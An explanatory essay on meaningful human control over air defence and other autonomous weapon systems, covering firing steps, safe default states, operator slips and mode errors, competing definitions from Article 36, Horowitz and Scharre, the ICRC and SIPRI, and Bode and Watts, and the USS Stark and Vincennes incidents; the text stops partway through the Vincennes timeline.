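# Meaningful Human Control over Weapon Systems, and Whether Safe Default Settings Protect against Operator Error

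## Firing steps, safe states and the ways a human check can fail

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must understand and influence a use of force well enough to be answerable for it. Governments, armed forces and campaigners define it differently in their dispute over autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Much of the dispute concerns future weapons, but armed forces have relied for decades on machines that do much of the work of selecting and attacking targets. The most common are air defence systems, which find, track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) cite an estimate that at least 89 states operate them.

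One question is what a person must know and be able to do for their control over such a weapon to count as meaningful. Another is whether the weapon's design protects people from the operator's errors. Many weapons stay in a safe state until somebody deliberately enables them, but whether this protects people depends on the error.

Bode and Watts examined 28 air defence systems and several shootdowns of civilian and friendly aircraft, then set out what an operator needs to exercise control. The operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, and what is happening outside. The operator must also be able to question the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it, and to abort the attack. Someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding why, does not exercise control in their sense. These conditions concern the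 operator's knowledge and opportunity to intervene, so an operator could meet all of them and still press the wrong key.

### The stages of an engagement

An engagement is the firing of a weapon at a particular target, and it begins well before launch. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, spent more than 35 years working with the Army's Patriot air and missile defence system. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's decision cycle in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The table follows that cycle, with a separate row for the state of the launcher.

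| Stage | What happens | The person in semi-automatic mode | The person in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar picks up an object; a computer works out its speed and path | Watches the display | Watches the display |
| Classify | The computer assigns a type, such as aircraft or ballistic missile | Compares the label with outside information | Does the same, if time allows |
| Identify | Equipment and crew judge whose object it is and whether it is hostile | Applies the rules of engagement | Applies them, if time allows |
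| Decide | The engagement goes ahead or does not | Must authorise it, or nothing fires | Must stop it, or the system fires |
| Enable | A launcher goes from standby to ready | Orders or makes the change | Orders or makes the change |
| Fire | The launcher releases a missile | Has already acted | Need not have acted on this target at all |
| Abort | The missile is in flight | Can still call it off | Can still call it off |

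According to Bode and Watts, the system helps identify an object by comparing its path with approved engagement zones, which are based on the known routes of civilian and friendly military aircraft. Some systems also have an "identification, friend or foe" device, meant to limit attacks on one's own side. The crew consults the rules of engagement, the orders that state when it may shoot. If several targets appear together, the computer ranks them.

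Enabling has no fixed place in this order. A crew may set its launchers to ready hours before any target appears, or leave them in standby when a target is already on the screen.

Writers on autonomous weapons distinguish between a person in the loop, who must approve each engagement, as in semi-automatic mode, and a person on the loop, who watches and can intervene, as in automatic mode. Hawley also calls being on the loop supervisory control, and notes that the supervisor's information comes through a machine, typically a computer. Patriot's automatic mode gave supervisors few points at which they could influence an engagement. It was still clearly useful for ballistic missile engagements, which Hawley judges too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly.

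Bode and Watts draw the line between "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently, using a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. They count a person who approves a target selected by a program as on the loop, because that person only reacts to the machine's suggestions. To be in the loop, a person must deliberate about a target or choose one from a list. Bode and Watts add that when the system runs at machine pace, the required approval becomes in practice a veto with a time limit. That is a fair point about how much thought goes into an approval, but it obscures the fact that a system that needs approval won't fire if the operator freezes, while one that allows a veto will.

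DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, goes further and argues that the image of a loop suits simpler, linear systems and is no longer useful now that systems are more complex, even if people take comfort in having a place in or on the loop. The image does show who must act for a weapon to fire, but not what that person knows.

### What makes a state safe

Interlocks and safe states are easier to explain with a machine tool than with a missile launcher. *Safety of machinery* (2024), the final draft of a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an interlock as a device that prevents hazardous machine functions under stated conditions, generally for as long as a guard is open. If a worker opens the interlocked, hinged guard around a milling machine's cutter while the cutter is turning, the control system commands the machine to enter a safe state.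 If the guard also has a lock, it stays locked until the danger has passed.

Closing the guard does not start the cutter; the worker still has to press start. The ISO text states that, for locking guards, closing and locking allow the hazardous functions to operate but do not by themselves start them. Similarly, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that releasing an emergency stop button permit a restart without causing one. Because starting the cutter is a separate step, a worker who closes the guard with a hand in the wrong place has a moment to notice.

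The same terms apply to weapons. An interlock is a device or software rule that blocks an action until a stated condition holds. A launcher in standby has power but cannot fire until someone brings it to ready. Bringing it to ready is an enabling step, a deliberate human action that moves the weapon out of its safe state. A default-safe setting is any design or procedure in which the weapon cannot fire unless someone acts.

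By this definition semi-automatic mode is default-safe on its own, because silence from the operator means no launch. Automatic mode is not. A crew can make it so by holding the launchers in standby, as US forces did with Patriot in Iraq in 2003 before a battery shot down a friendly aircraft. The following conditions show what such a precaution does and how long it lasts:

- In semi-automatic mode, a missile leaves if a target meets the computer's criteria, a launcher is ready, and an operator has authorised the engagement.
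- In automatic mode, a missile leaves if a target meets the computer's criteria, a launcher is ready, and no operator has stopped the engagement.

While the launcher is in standby, neither rule produces a launch. Once it is ready, semi-automatic mode still requires a human act to fire, but automatic mode fires at a target without one. If a target is already waiting, the step that ends standby therefore both permits firing and triggers it. Industrial machinery is deliberately designed to keep permission to start separate from the start itself. The European Union's regulation lets machinery in automatic mode start or restart without intervention only where this creates no hazardous situation, a condition that a loaded missile launcher can hardly meet.

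People also bypass interlocks deliberately. ISO calls this "defeat" and lists coins, keys, adhesive tape and string as objects used to do it. An interlock that slows the work gives its users a motive to disable it. Deliberate bypassing is a separate problem from operator error, but it exposes the weapon to every error the interlock would have caught.

### Slips, mistakes and mode errors

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, analysed about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from a personal collection, and defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorts errors by whether the actions went as planned and, if so, whether they achieved their aim. A physician who writes 5 milligrams for 0.5 has made a slip. A physician who applies the wrong formula to the dose of a patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake, because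 the plan itself was wrong even though the action followed it. Reason classes memory failures, such as a nurse giving a dose late, separately as lapses.

An invented air defence crew can supply an example of each error that matters for an enabling step.

- Slip: an operator reaches to silence an alarm and presses the neighbouring key, which brings a launcher to ready.
- Mistake: an operator takes a friendly helicopter with a broken transponder for an enemy drone and authorises the shot.
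- Mode error: an operator presses a key that, on the tracking page, marks an object for closer watching. The console is on the engagement page, where the same key assigns a missile to it.

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode of a system but is taken while the system is in another. Norman took the name from text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode deleted the whole manuscript and then lost the ability to undo the deletion. Norman classes such errors as slips, though he concedes that the intention and the execution are both sound and that the fault lies in how the person has read the situation. By Reason's test, they could equally be called mistakes. The distinction matters in designing a firing control because a person making a mode error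 feels no doubt at the moment of acting, unlike someone whose hand lands on the wrong key.

MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety*, a set of course notes on design, mentions numerous fatal shootings in which police officers claimed to have fired a gun when they meant to use a Taser. Officers in that position stand to benefit from the claim, so these cases are better evidence that such a slip is plausible than of how often it occurs.

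### Three ways past an enabling step

An operator can take the enabling step by accident, and this is the failure that designers can do the most to prevent. The European Union's regulation requires that a control cause a hazardous effect only when someone operates it deliberately. For portable impact tools such as nail guns, it requires a device that blocks the blow unless the user presses the tool properly against the material, so bumping the trigger alone does nothing. Where necessary, the tool must also work only if the user operates that device and the trigger in a set order.

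Requiring two steps to fire makes an accidental firing less likely, because both steps must go wrong. The chance of that is the chance that the first goes wrong multiplied by the chance that the second goes wrong given that the first has. If an operator hits a wrong key once in 1,000 opportunities (an invented figure) and the two errors are independent, both will happen once in a million. The second step also gives the operator more time to notice a mistake. Norman found that people often catch a slip just as they begin it, though sometimes too late to stop it.

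Practice can erode this protection. According to Norman's theory, a skilled person needs to intend only the top level of a familiar sequence, and the component movements then largely follow automatically. A strong habit can even displace a different intention: "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." If a crew has drilled "ready, then fire" several hundred times, the two steps may have become a single action even though they are still wired separately, in which case the multiplication above no longer holds.

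An operator can also take the step on purpose, in the false belief that the target is hostile. Covers, keys and confirmation prompts do little in this case. An operator who has mistaken the helicopter for a drone will lift the cover, turn the key and confirm, because each step fits that belief. The chance of the second step given the first is then close to one, so a misidentification rate of one in 1,000 stays at about one in 1,000 however many switches follow. Engineers speak of a common cause when one fault or false belief defeats several safeguards at once. The operator lacks the understanding of the situation that Bode and Watts demand, and more switches do not provide it. A further step helps only if it adds information that could contradict the belief, such as from a separate sensor or a second person with a different source. A second person who reads the same computer display, and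 who may accept its output too readily, adds less protection than an independent check would.

Finally, an operator can judge the target correctly, or intend no attack at all, and still be wrong about what the step will do. Examples are the mode error on the invented console and an order to bring launchers to ready, given by someone who believes that a further approval will follow. In both cases, the person lacks knowledge of the system. The European Union's regulation addresses this by requiring that each position of a mode selector be clearly identifiable and correspond to a single mode, and that a control that performs several different actions display the action clearly and ask for confirmation where necessary. Whether the prompt helps depends on its wording. A person with a false belief about the console will answer yes to "Are you sure?", but a message that a missile will launch at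 once at a named track can alert that person to the mistake. Even that fails if the officer who gives the order sits at another post and never sees the message.

People also discover errors after the act through surprise. Norman argues that detection requires feedback and a discrepancy between what the person expected and what happened. If someone launches a missile by accident, or when they expected only to prepare the weapon, the missile's departure is the discrepancy, and the crew may have seconds in which to abort. If an operator launches at a misidentified aircraft, the missile does what the operator expected, so nothing prompts an abort unless new information about the target arrives.

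### When the weapon stays safe and someone needed it

A weapon can fail by firing when it should not or by not firing when it should, and a default-safe setting guards against only the first failure. An air defence system that stays in standby during an attack leaves the people it was meant to protect undefended, whereas the owner of a milling machine that stops without cause loses some production.

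The errors described above can also keep a crew from firing when it should. A crew member can knock a launcher back into standby, mistake an attacker for a friend, or wait for the system to fire by itself when it is in semi-automatic mode. Crew members can also simply forget to act. Reason expects omissions to be the most frequent single type of error, because a necessary act can be lost when people make the plan, while they hold the intention in memory, when they carry it out, or when they check their progress. Omissions are also hard to notice. Norman observes that if a person has forgotten both the action and the intention, little remains to alert either that person or an onlooker.

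If a weapon's switch stays where it is set, an operator can also leave the weapon live by forgetting to switch it back to safe. Some machinery instead uses a control that works only while the operator holds it. The European Union's machinery regulation generally requires this for hazardous functions when a machine must run with its guard open. Such a control is harder to use on a weapon, because a crew on watch for hours cannot easily hold down a switch.

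Extra steps take time, and a fast missile may leave a crew very little. A crew that fears being late has reason to enable its weapons early and leave them enabled, which removes the protection before any target appears. Designers of many warning systems accept false alarms on the principle that it is better to be safe than sorry. Reason warns that the same principle can be catastrophic in a military defence system, and that false alarms also erode operators' trust in their warnings. After a run of false alarms, a crew may hesitate over a real one.

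## What "meaningful human control" has been taken to require

An approval button ensures that somebody acts before a weapon fires, but that person may know almost nothing about the target. Campaigners coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to demand more than the press of a button. It first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British group Article 36, which had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots the year before and helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

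Article 36 was responding to the British government. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that once an unmanned aircraft could find targets and report them to a supervisor, letting it fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be legal if the aircraft's control system applied the laws of war properly. Article 36 pointed out that somebody would always set some parameters for an autonomous weapon's mission, and that this alone was not enough. The minister's promise therefore ruled out very little unless "human control" was qualified further.

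The group asked the government to commit to meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and to spell out what that involved. It also wanted a firmer promise not to develop weapons that could attack without such control, and British support for a treaty. It set three conditions for such control. The operator and the planners must know about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why a particular object has been suggested as a target. An operator must start the attack by a positive act. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

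These conditions rested on an argument about law. The ministry had treated applying the laws of war as a hard problem for software. The rule of proportionality, for example, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 36 objected that no formula determines when the harm becomes excessive. The law leaves that judgment to a person, and in the group's view the law has force because people who could break it choose to comply. If that is right, making the machine more accurate does not remove the objection, though it might satisfy someone worried only about mistaken attacks.

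### A ship's gun with one approval button

In this invented example, a warship carries a radar-guided gun as its last defence against missiles. A computer looks for anything flying low and fast towards the ship. When it detects something, it lights a button, and the gun fires for as long as a sailor holds the button down. A missile detected 3 kilometres away and travelling at 300 metres a second will arrive in ten seconds. If the gun must start firing five seconds before impact, the sailor has five seconds to decide whether to press the button.

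The ship is in open ocean. After a warning of attack, the captain has turned the gun on for two hours, closed the surrounding area to ships and aircraft, and broadcast the closure. Engineers found during testing that a friendly jet flying low towards the ship also matches the computer's criteria. The captain has read their report, but the sailor has not and sees only a symbol on a screen.

The sailor performs a positive act, but has little idea why the computer has picked out this object. Article 36 (2015) later stated that control must amount to more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction, and by that test the sailor's approval contributes little to meaningful control. The captain knows much more, but whether that can make up for the sailor's ignorance depends on what counts as one attack. Article 36 accepted that a single attack might include several target objects,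 but held that control stops being meaningful if a weapon makes multiple attacks that each need fresh thought about the target, the context and the likely effects. The captain may have given these enough thought if the whole two-hour watch is one attack, but nobody has done so if every incoming object is a separate attack.

That difficulty grew as the phrase spread. By 2014 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) had found people using it without the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over a weapon system as a whole, over its selection and attack of targets, or over each attack. The captain controls the gun as a whole but arguably not each attack.

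### Starting from the weapons in use

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from existing military practice. They argued that a definition is of little use if it describes a kind of control that has rarely or never existed in war, because it then doesn't help identify what is new about autonomy. They applied this argument to a 2014 proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), another campaigning body, that a commander must have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fought without full awareness since at least the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be stopped once it is released.

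They do think that pressing a button can fall short of meaningful human control. If a person in a room must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon, that person fires the weapon without meaningfully controlling it. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. But unlike the person in the room, the pilot combines the output of these systems with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation, and then judges whether to fire.

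From cases like these, Horowitz and Scharre drew three conditions:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

The ship's gun meets these conditions better than the sailor's position suggests. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defences that fire by themselves under human supervision, and they considered such defences acceptable. People control these systems by writing their rules of engagement, deciding when to activate them, and watching so that they can turn them off. So the captain's decision to turn on the gun can satisfy the first two conditions. The sailor doesn't know about the problem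 with low-flying jets, which breaches the third condition, but the navy could fix that with a short lesson. The navy could even remove the approval button and still meet the conditions, as long as somebody could switch off the gun.

### Limits set before the shooting starts

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) is a joint study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The core problem it identifies is that an autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. According to the study, that person must still be reasonably certain about the effects, and must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in the specific attack.

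Boulanin and colleagues sort the available control measures into three types. People can limit the weapon itself, for example by restricting its targets, area and running time, or by having it shut down when something goes wrong. They can control the environment with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings. Or they can rely on human-machine interaction, with a trained person who supervises the weapon and can intervene. Boulanin and colleagues expect every realistic use to need a combination of these, and think no single combination suits all cases. A weapon aimed at people will probably always need close human involvement, because a soldier can surrender or fall wounded at any moment and so become unlawful to attack. For a weapon aimed only at objects, tight limits on the weapon and its surroundings might sometimes be enough without supervision.

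One of their examples is a ship defending itself against many missiles. People cannot identify and select targets at that speed, so stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings have to compensate. The invented gun probably passes the test for meaningful human control in the open ocean, because it runs for two hours, fires only at low, fast objects, and operates in an area the captain has closed. The same gun fails in a busy strait, where ferries and airliners pass and the captain cannot close the area.

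The approval button adds little to either verdict. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if a person merely rubber-stamps the computer's choice, the weapon may in effect be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. They also doubt that one person can supervise such a weapon alone, and cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed:

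N(humans) = N(vehicles) + N(payloads) + 1

A payload here is something the vehicle carries, such as a weapon, and the final person is a safety officer, so one vehicle with one gun needs three people. The formula suits robotic vehicles better than a crewed warship, but a single sailor at a console still falls well short of it. Having too many supervisors also makes coordination worse.

### What the person at the console can question

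Bode and Watts focus mainly on the operator, who must understand the system, understand the situation and be able to question the machine's choice. In practice, the operator needs a mental picture of how the system reaches its decisions and sources of information outside the system to check them against. Bode and Watts accept that limits on the weapon and its surroundings matter, but they argue that air defence systems already operate under such limits and that human control over them still fails at the moment of attack.

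The sailor meets none of the three conditions. Training could teach the sailor how the computer chooses, but the sailor would still have only the computer's own symbol to judge the situation by, and five seconds is too short to challenge it. A second radar and a direct line to air traffic controllers would help if the sailor had a minute to use them, but the missile will arrive sooner than that. The sailor does have the power to abort, which Bode and Watts also ask for, because letting go of the button stops the gun.

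Bode and Watts want international law to treat their conditions as hard limits on the development of autonomous weapons. Applied strictly, those limits would exclude many last-second defences, including some that protect crews from missiles no human could stop unaided. Boulanin and colleagues avoid that result by letting restrictions set in advance replace some judgement in the moment. The two accounts disagree mainly about whether such restrictions can do this, and the answer depends on how well the restrictions hold. If a damaged friendly jet enters the closed area and heads for the ship, the captain's precautions have already failed, and only the sailor can still prevent the weapon from attacking it.

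### Reasons and responsibility

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more abstract account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility on which people control what they do if they act through a process that is their own and responds to reasons. They applied this theory to a whole system of people, software and devices, and derived two conditions for meaningful human control.

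They called the first condition "tracking". The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many layers of technology separate a person from the outcome. One way to test this is to change the facts and ask whether the system would behave differently. Suppose the low, fast object were a friendly jet. The computer would still light the button, and the sailor would still have no grounds to hesitate. The gun fails to track the reason not to shoot unless someone else, such as an air controller, would notice the jet and have the gun turned off in time.

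Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible. The captain meets this condition, having read the engineers' report and turned on the gun anyway. But the condition is easier to meet than it looks. The engineers might have met it alone if the report had never reached the captain, even though they had no part in the decision to use the gun that day.

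The table applies all these accounts to the gun. The second column describes the original case. In the third, the sailor has learned about low-flying jets, and in the fourth, the ship enters a busy strait with this better-trained sailor aboard. The verdicts are inferences from each account's conditions.

| Account | Open ocean | Sailor trained | Busy strait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Passes only if the whole watch is one attack | Same | Fails, because each target needs fresh thought |
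| Horowitz and Scharre | Fails on training | Passes | Fails unless the captain knows enough to attack lawfully |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Probably passes, though they regard training as fundamental | Passes | Fails |
| Bode and Watts's three conditions | Fails all three | Fails two | Fails two |
| Tracking | Fails if a friendly jet could stray in unnoticed | Same | Fails |
| Tracing | Passes, through the captain | Passes | Passes |

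The result of tracing is the same throughout because tracing establishes who is responsible for the gun, not how likely the gun is to hit the wrong target. A captain who knowingly takes it into the strait is responsible for a great deal.

### Has air defence lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts argue more broadly, from their study of air defence, that decades of practice have created an unspoken norm, a shared sense of what is appropriate, under which a very small human role passes for control. Armed forces adopted this norm gradually. During the Second World War, the US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight corrected automatically for a target's movement, but a gunner still had to follow the aircraft by hand. Faster aircraft and missiles then reduced the time available. After missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967, the United States developed Phalanx, a ship's gun that can detect, track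 and engage targets by itself. By 2017 its makers had produced more than 850 for over twenty states.

The law did little to slow this. Since 1987 the United States has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence system uses lethal fire, but Bode and Watts found that nobody had defined the term. They report Hawley's judgement that the requirement made only a minimal difference to how the Army developed and ran such systems, and in practice meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". Bode and Watts fear that by the time diplomats try to define meaningful human control, military practice will already have set a low standard for it.

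Their evidence is stronger for some parts of this argument than for others. They chose which shootdowns to examine in detail because those had gone wrong, so the cases show how operators lose control but not how often. Their catalogue of 28 systems rests on public sources, which contain little about what operators actually do. They infer the norm from the fact that states kept adding automation after well-known failures, but states may have had another reason, such as the belief that undefended ships and bases were the greater danger.

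Horowitz and Scharre agree with much of the history. They also observed that supervised defences had been in service for decades, and added that this had raised no significant questions about their legality. They see this long acceptance as a reason to reject any definition that would exclude such weapons. Bode and Watts think that states grew used to the weapons without examining them, so the acceptance does not show whether the operators were in control. A test based on existing practice cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides disagree about whether that practice is adequate.

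### Who exercises control, and when

Horowitz and Scharre ask, but do not answer, which decision meaningful human control refers to when a squad enters a building to kill enemy fighters. One commander wrote the rules of engagement, another authorised the mission, and each soldier has a fraction of a second to decide whether the person in the room is a combatant. In a planned air strike, the pilot carries out the mission without having chosen the target, which lawyers, staff officers and commanders may all have approved before takeoff.

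Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, used this feature of ordinary operations to challenge the focus on the trigger. She argues that many people share control over the use of force, starting at the planning stage. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* similarly divides control among developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the training data, and if those data are unrepresentative, a weapon may systematically misidentify targets. Engineers can thus settle a question of legal compliance without consulting a lawyer. Commanders decide where the weapon may operate, for how long and against what. Operators guide, observe and stop it, but they tire, trust the machine too much and often cannot keep pace, so in some ways they have the least control of the three groups.

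This fits the ship's gun fairly well. By the time the button lights up, the engineers have determined which objects can light it, and the captain has determined which are likely to be nearby. Both had weeks or hours to think, while the sailor has five seconds. Just Security also sensibly argues that a commander doesn't need to be able to write code, any more than to know the physics of a bullet, as long as somebody explains the risks.

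Boulanin and colleagues agree that people should exercise control at several stages. Diplomats at the United Nations have divided a weapon's life into phases, from early research to the assessment after an attack. Boulanin and colleagues object to the tendency to treat these phases as equally important. An engineer cannot know who will be near the target on a given day, so involvement at an earlier stage cannot replace control at the point of use. They would first establish what a user must be able to do during a specific attack, then require designers and trainers to make it possible. They also note the ethical worry that spreading decisions among many people may weaken each person's sense of responsibility.

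Mistakes in the early stages can also affect more ships, which is another reason not to rely on those stages alone. A sailor's mistake makes one gun fire wrongly, but if the engineers set the criteria too broadly, every ship in the fleet has the same fault, and it can mislead every crew that trusts the computer. Testing may find such a fault before anyone gets hurt, as it did with the low-flying jet, but that protects people only if someone who can act on the finding hears about it.

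The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) compares the differing positions of European governments. Germany wants human control in both design and use, with the amount depending on the context. France also considers development, programming and the operational limits on a system, and is somewhat more permissive about when a person must intervene. The United Kingdom refers to "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout a system's life, which is close to the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". All three can say they support human control, but a manufacturer could get a different answer from each about the ship's gun.

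### Is the word too vague?

Manufacturers have a practical interest in what meaningful human control requires. According to the Lieber Institute, the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, makes such control over lethal decisions a condition of funding. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition the phrase could become a pleasant catchphrase or, worse, lead people to think they had solved a problem they had only named.

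Holland Michel (2026) has since sharpened the complaint in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that blames the word "meaningful" for a major part of the deadlock in more than a dozen years of talks. States cannot build a common rule on the word because it covers two very different views of control. Some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises control by coding part of the targeting software, after which the weapon can make its own decisions in battle.

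Holland Michel also finds the standard too passive. It can require a means of intervening and an accountable chain of command without requiring the user ever to intervene. A navy could meet it by giving the sailor a stop button and naming the responsible officer, even if nobody ever used the button. This objection is stronger than the one about vagueness, because defining the equipment and the chain of command more exactly would not answer it.

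Defenders of the phrase think some of its vagueness is useful. ICRAC (2019) praised its "constructive ambiguity", which let states start talking without first agreeing on where automation ends and autonomy begins. Disagreement over that boundary was a real obstacle. The British defence ministry defined an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Critics called this threshold so high as to be unrealisable, and a House of Lords committee urged the government to bring its definition into line with those of other countries. Under such a definition, a government can deny having autonomous weapons while revealing little about the weapons it does have. This is harder to do when the question is what people must control, and how. Boulanin and colleagues add that a standard based on the human role will not go out of date with each new technology.

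The defence is stronger at the start of a negotiation than at the end. ICRAC itself described the phrase as a placeholder and set out to give it more precise content. Horowitz and Scharre, and Bode and Watts, have also tried to do this, but they give opposite answers about a trained crew in open ocean. A treaty that used the phrase without choosing between their accounts would leave the choice to each state.

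Holland Michel would replace "meaningful" with "mindful". A mindful user is present, undistracted and aware of their own biases, and accepts nothing the machine produces without question. Designers can encourage this by making the user think before acting, for instance by having the weapon's interface require the user to check through other sources that no civilians are near the target. This proposal is useful because the other sources could contradict a false belief. But Holland Michel calls mindfulness measurable without explaining how to measure it, and also holds that a mindful act can't be rushed. The sailor has five seconds, so the gun seems to fail this standard wherever the ship is, much as it fails Bode and Watts's conditions.

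Holland Michel concedes that it may be too late to change the vocabulary, but suggests that investigators could at least use mindfulness as a standard after something has gone wrong. They would ask whether the user was attentive and whether they trusted the machine uncritically. An inquiry into the loss of a friendly jet could ask the sailor both questions, but it would also need to ask the captain why the engineers' report had never reached the console.

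## USS Stark and USS Vincennes: one ship that held fire and one that fired

During the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, both countries attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, where US warships patrolled. In May 1987 an Iraqi fighter hit the US frigate Stark with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after mistaking it for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. Both crews had set up their weapons so that nothing would fire at an aircraft unless someone acted. Stark's crew acted too late, and the Vincennes crew completed every step needed to fire on the airliner.

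### The hour before the attack on Stark

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack, and the U.S. Navy (2018) released his minute-by-minute account with the opinions blacked out. The crew had more than an hour's notice. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* puts the first warning, from an American radar aircraft, at 8 pm, and the first missile struck at about 9.09 pm.

At about 8.15 the captain, Glenn Brindel, visited the combat information centre, the room where the crew watches the radar and controls the weapons. He told the tactical action officer, who was in charge there, to watch the Iraqi aircraft closely, then went to the bridge and later to his cabin. Another ship kept reporting that the aircraft was flying a "ship attack profile", the pattern Iraqi pilots followed when hunting ships. Stark's own radar picked it up at about 9.01. Two minutes later, when it was 43 nautical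 miles away, a sailor asked to send it a standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer answered, "No, wait." At about 9.05 the pilot turned towards Stark, and nobody in the room noticed. The pilot launched one missile at 9.07 and another at 9.08, at about the time the crew sent their first radio warning.

By then most of the ship's defences still needed a step or two before the crew could use them. The Phalanx gun, meant to shoot down missiles at the last moment, stayed in standby throughout the attack. One of the two radars that could aim the ship's weapons was also in standby. The other was in search mode, and a technician locked it on to the aircraft only seconds before impact. The launchers for chaff, which confuses a missile's radar with a cloud of metal strips, were unarmed. A sailor went up on deck and armed them in about 45 seconds, but nobody fired them. Nobody ordered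 the anti-aircraft missiles or the 76 mm gun into action either.

Several people could have changed this. The tactical action officer could have ordered any of these steps during the previous hour, but assumed the aircraft would fly past. The technician who operated the Phalanx had gone to the toilet at about 8.50 without telling the tactical action officer. The ship's second-in-command, who had written authority to direct or relieve the tactical action officer, came in at about 9.04 on a routine matter but didn't ask what was happening. The second-in-command was sitting at the unstaffed weapons control console when an ensign needed it.

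Brindel could have ordered the weapons readied, but nobody told him that Stark had the aircraft on radar. He also believed that the ship was at readiness condition "yellow", while the tactical action officer and two others on watch believed it was at "white", a lower alert. Because he thought the weapons were closer to ready than they were, he had less reason to intervene.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Sharp blamed serious failures of command and accused Brindel of "laxness". Sharp also concluded that the combat system, if used properly, could have defended the ship before it was hit. Brindel and another officer resigned and avoided courts-martial. The House Armed Services Committee ran its own inquiry, but the Naval Institute considers Sharp's more authoritative because the committee interviewed only enlisted sailors.

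Sharp's findings support the criticism of the officers more than they support the confidence in the equipment. The Phalanx had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a misconnected wire, and the crew had not fired it in training for eight weeks. They also never turned the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire. Taking the Phalanx out of standby might therefore not have been enough to protect the ship, although the chaff and the anti-aircraft missiles did not depend on that wire.

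The rules of engagement allowed the crew to defend themselves. They made protecting the ship the captain's responsibility and stated that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack". Staff officers had briefed Stark that a deliberate attack on a US warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. Routine may have weakened the effect of that warning. The ship's messages indicate that since joining the force in the Gulf, the crew had never locked a fire-control radar on to any aircraft.

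Standby still made the crew's mistake more harmful. About four minutes passed between the pilot's turn and the first impact, which was enough time for some of the enabling steps, such as arming the chaff, which could be done in 45 seconds. But a crew that believes an approaching aircraft is harmless has no reason to take those steps. The Vincennes crew had to take several actions before their false belief could kill anyone, while the Stark crew only had to carry on as they were. *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (Crane, 2019) reports 21 wounded in addition to the 37 dead.

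### What Vincennes recorded and what its crew believed

On 3 July 1988 Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty later compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and the comments of two senior commanders. The table uses Iranian time and nautical miles.

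| Time | The ship's data | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 10.17 | Aircraft appears 47 miles away | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10.20 | 34 miles, about 6,200 feet, climbing | An operator reads a military transponder code and reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10.21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | Vincennes tells the admiral commanding the force that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
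| 10.22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain holds fire |
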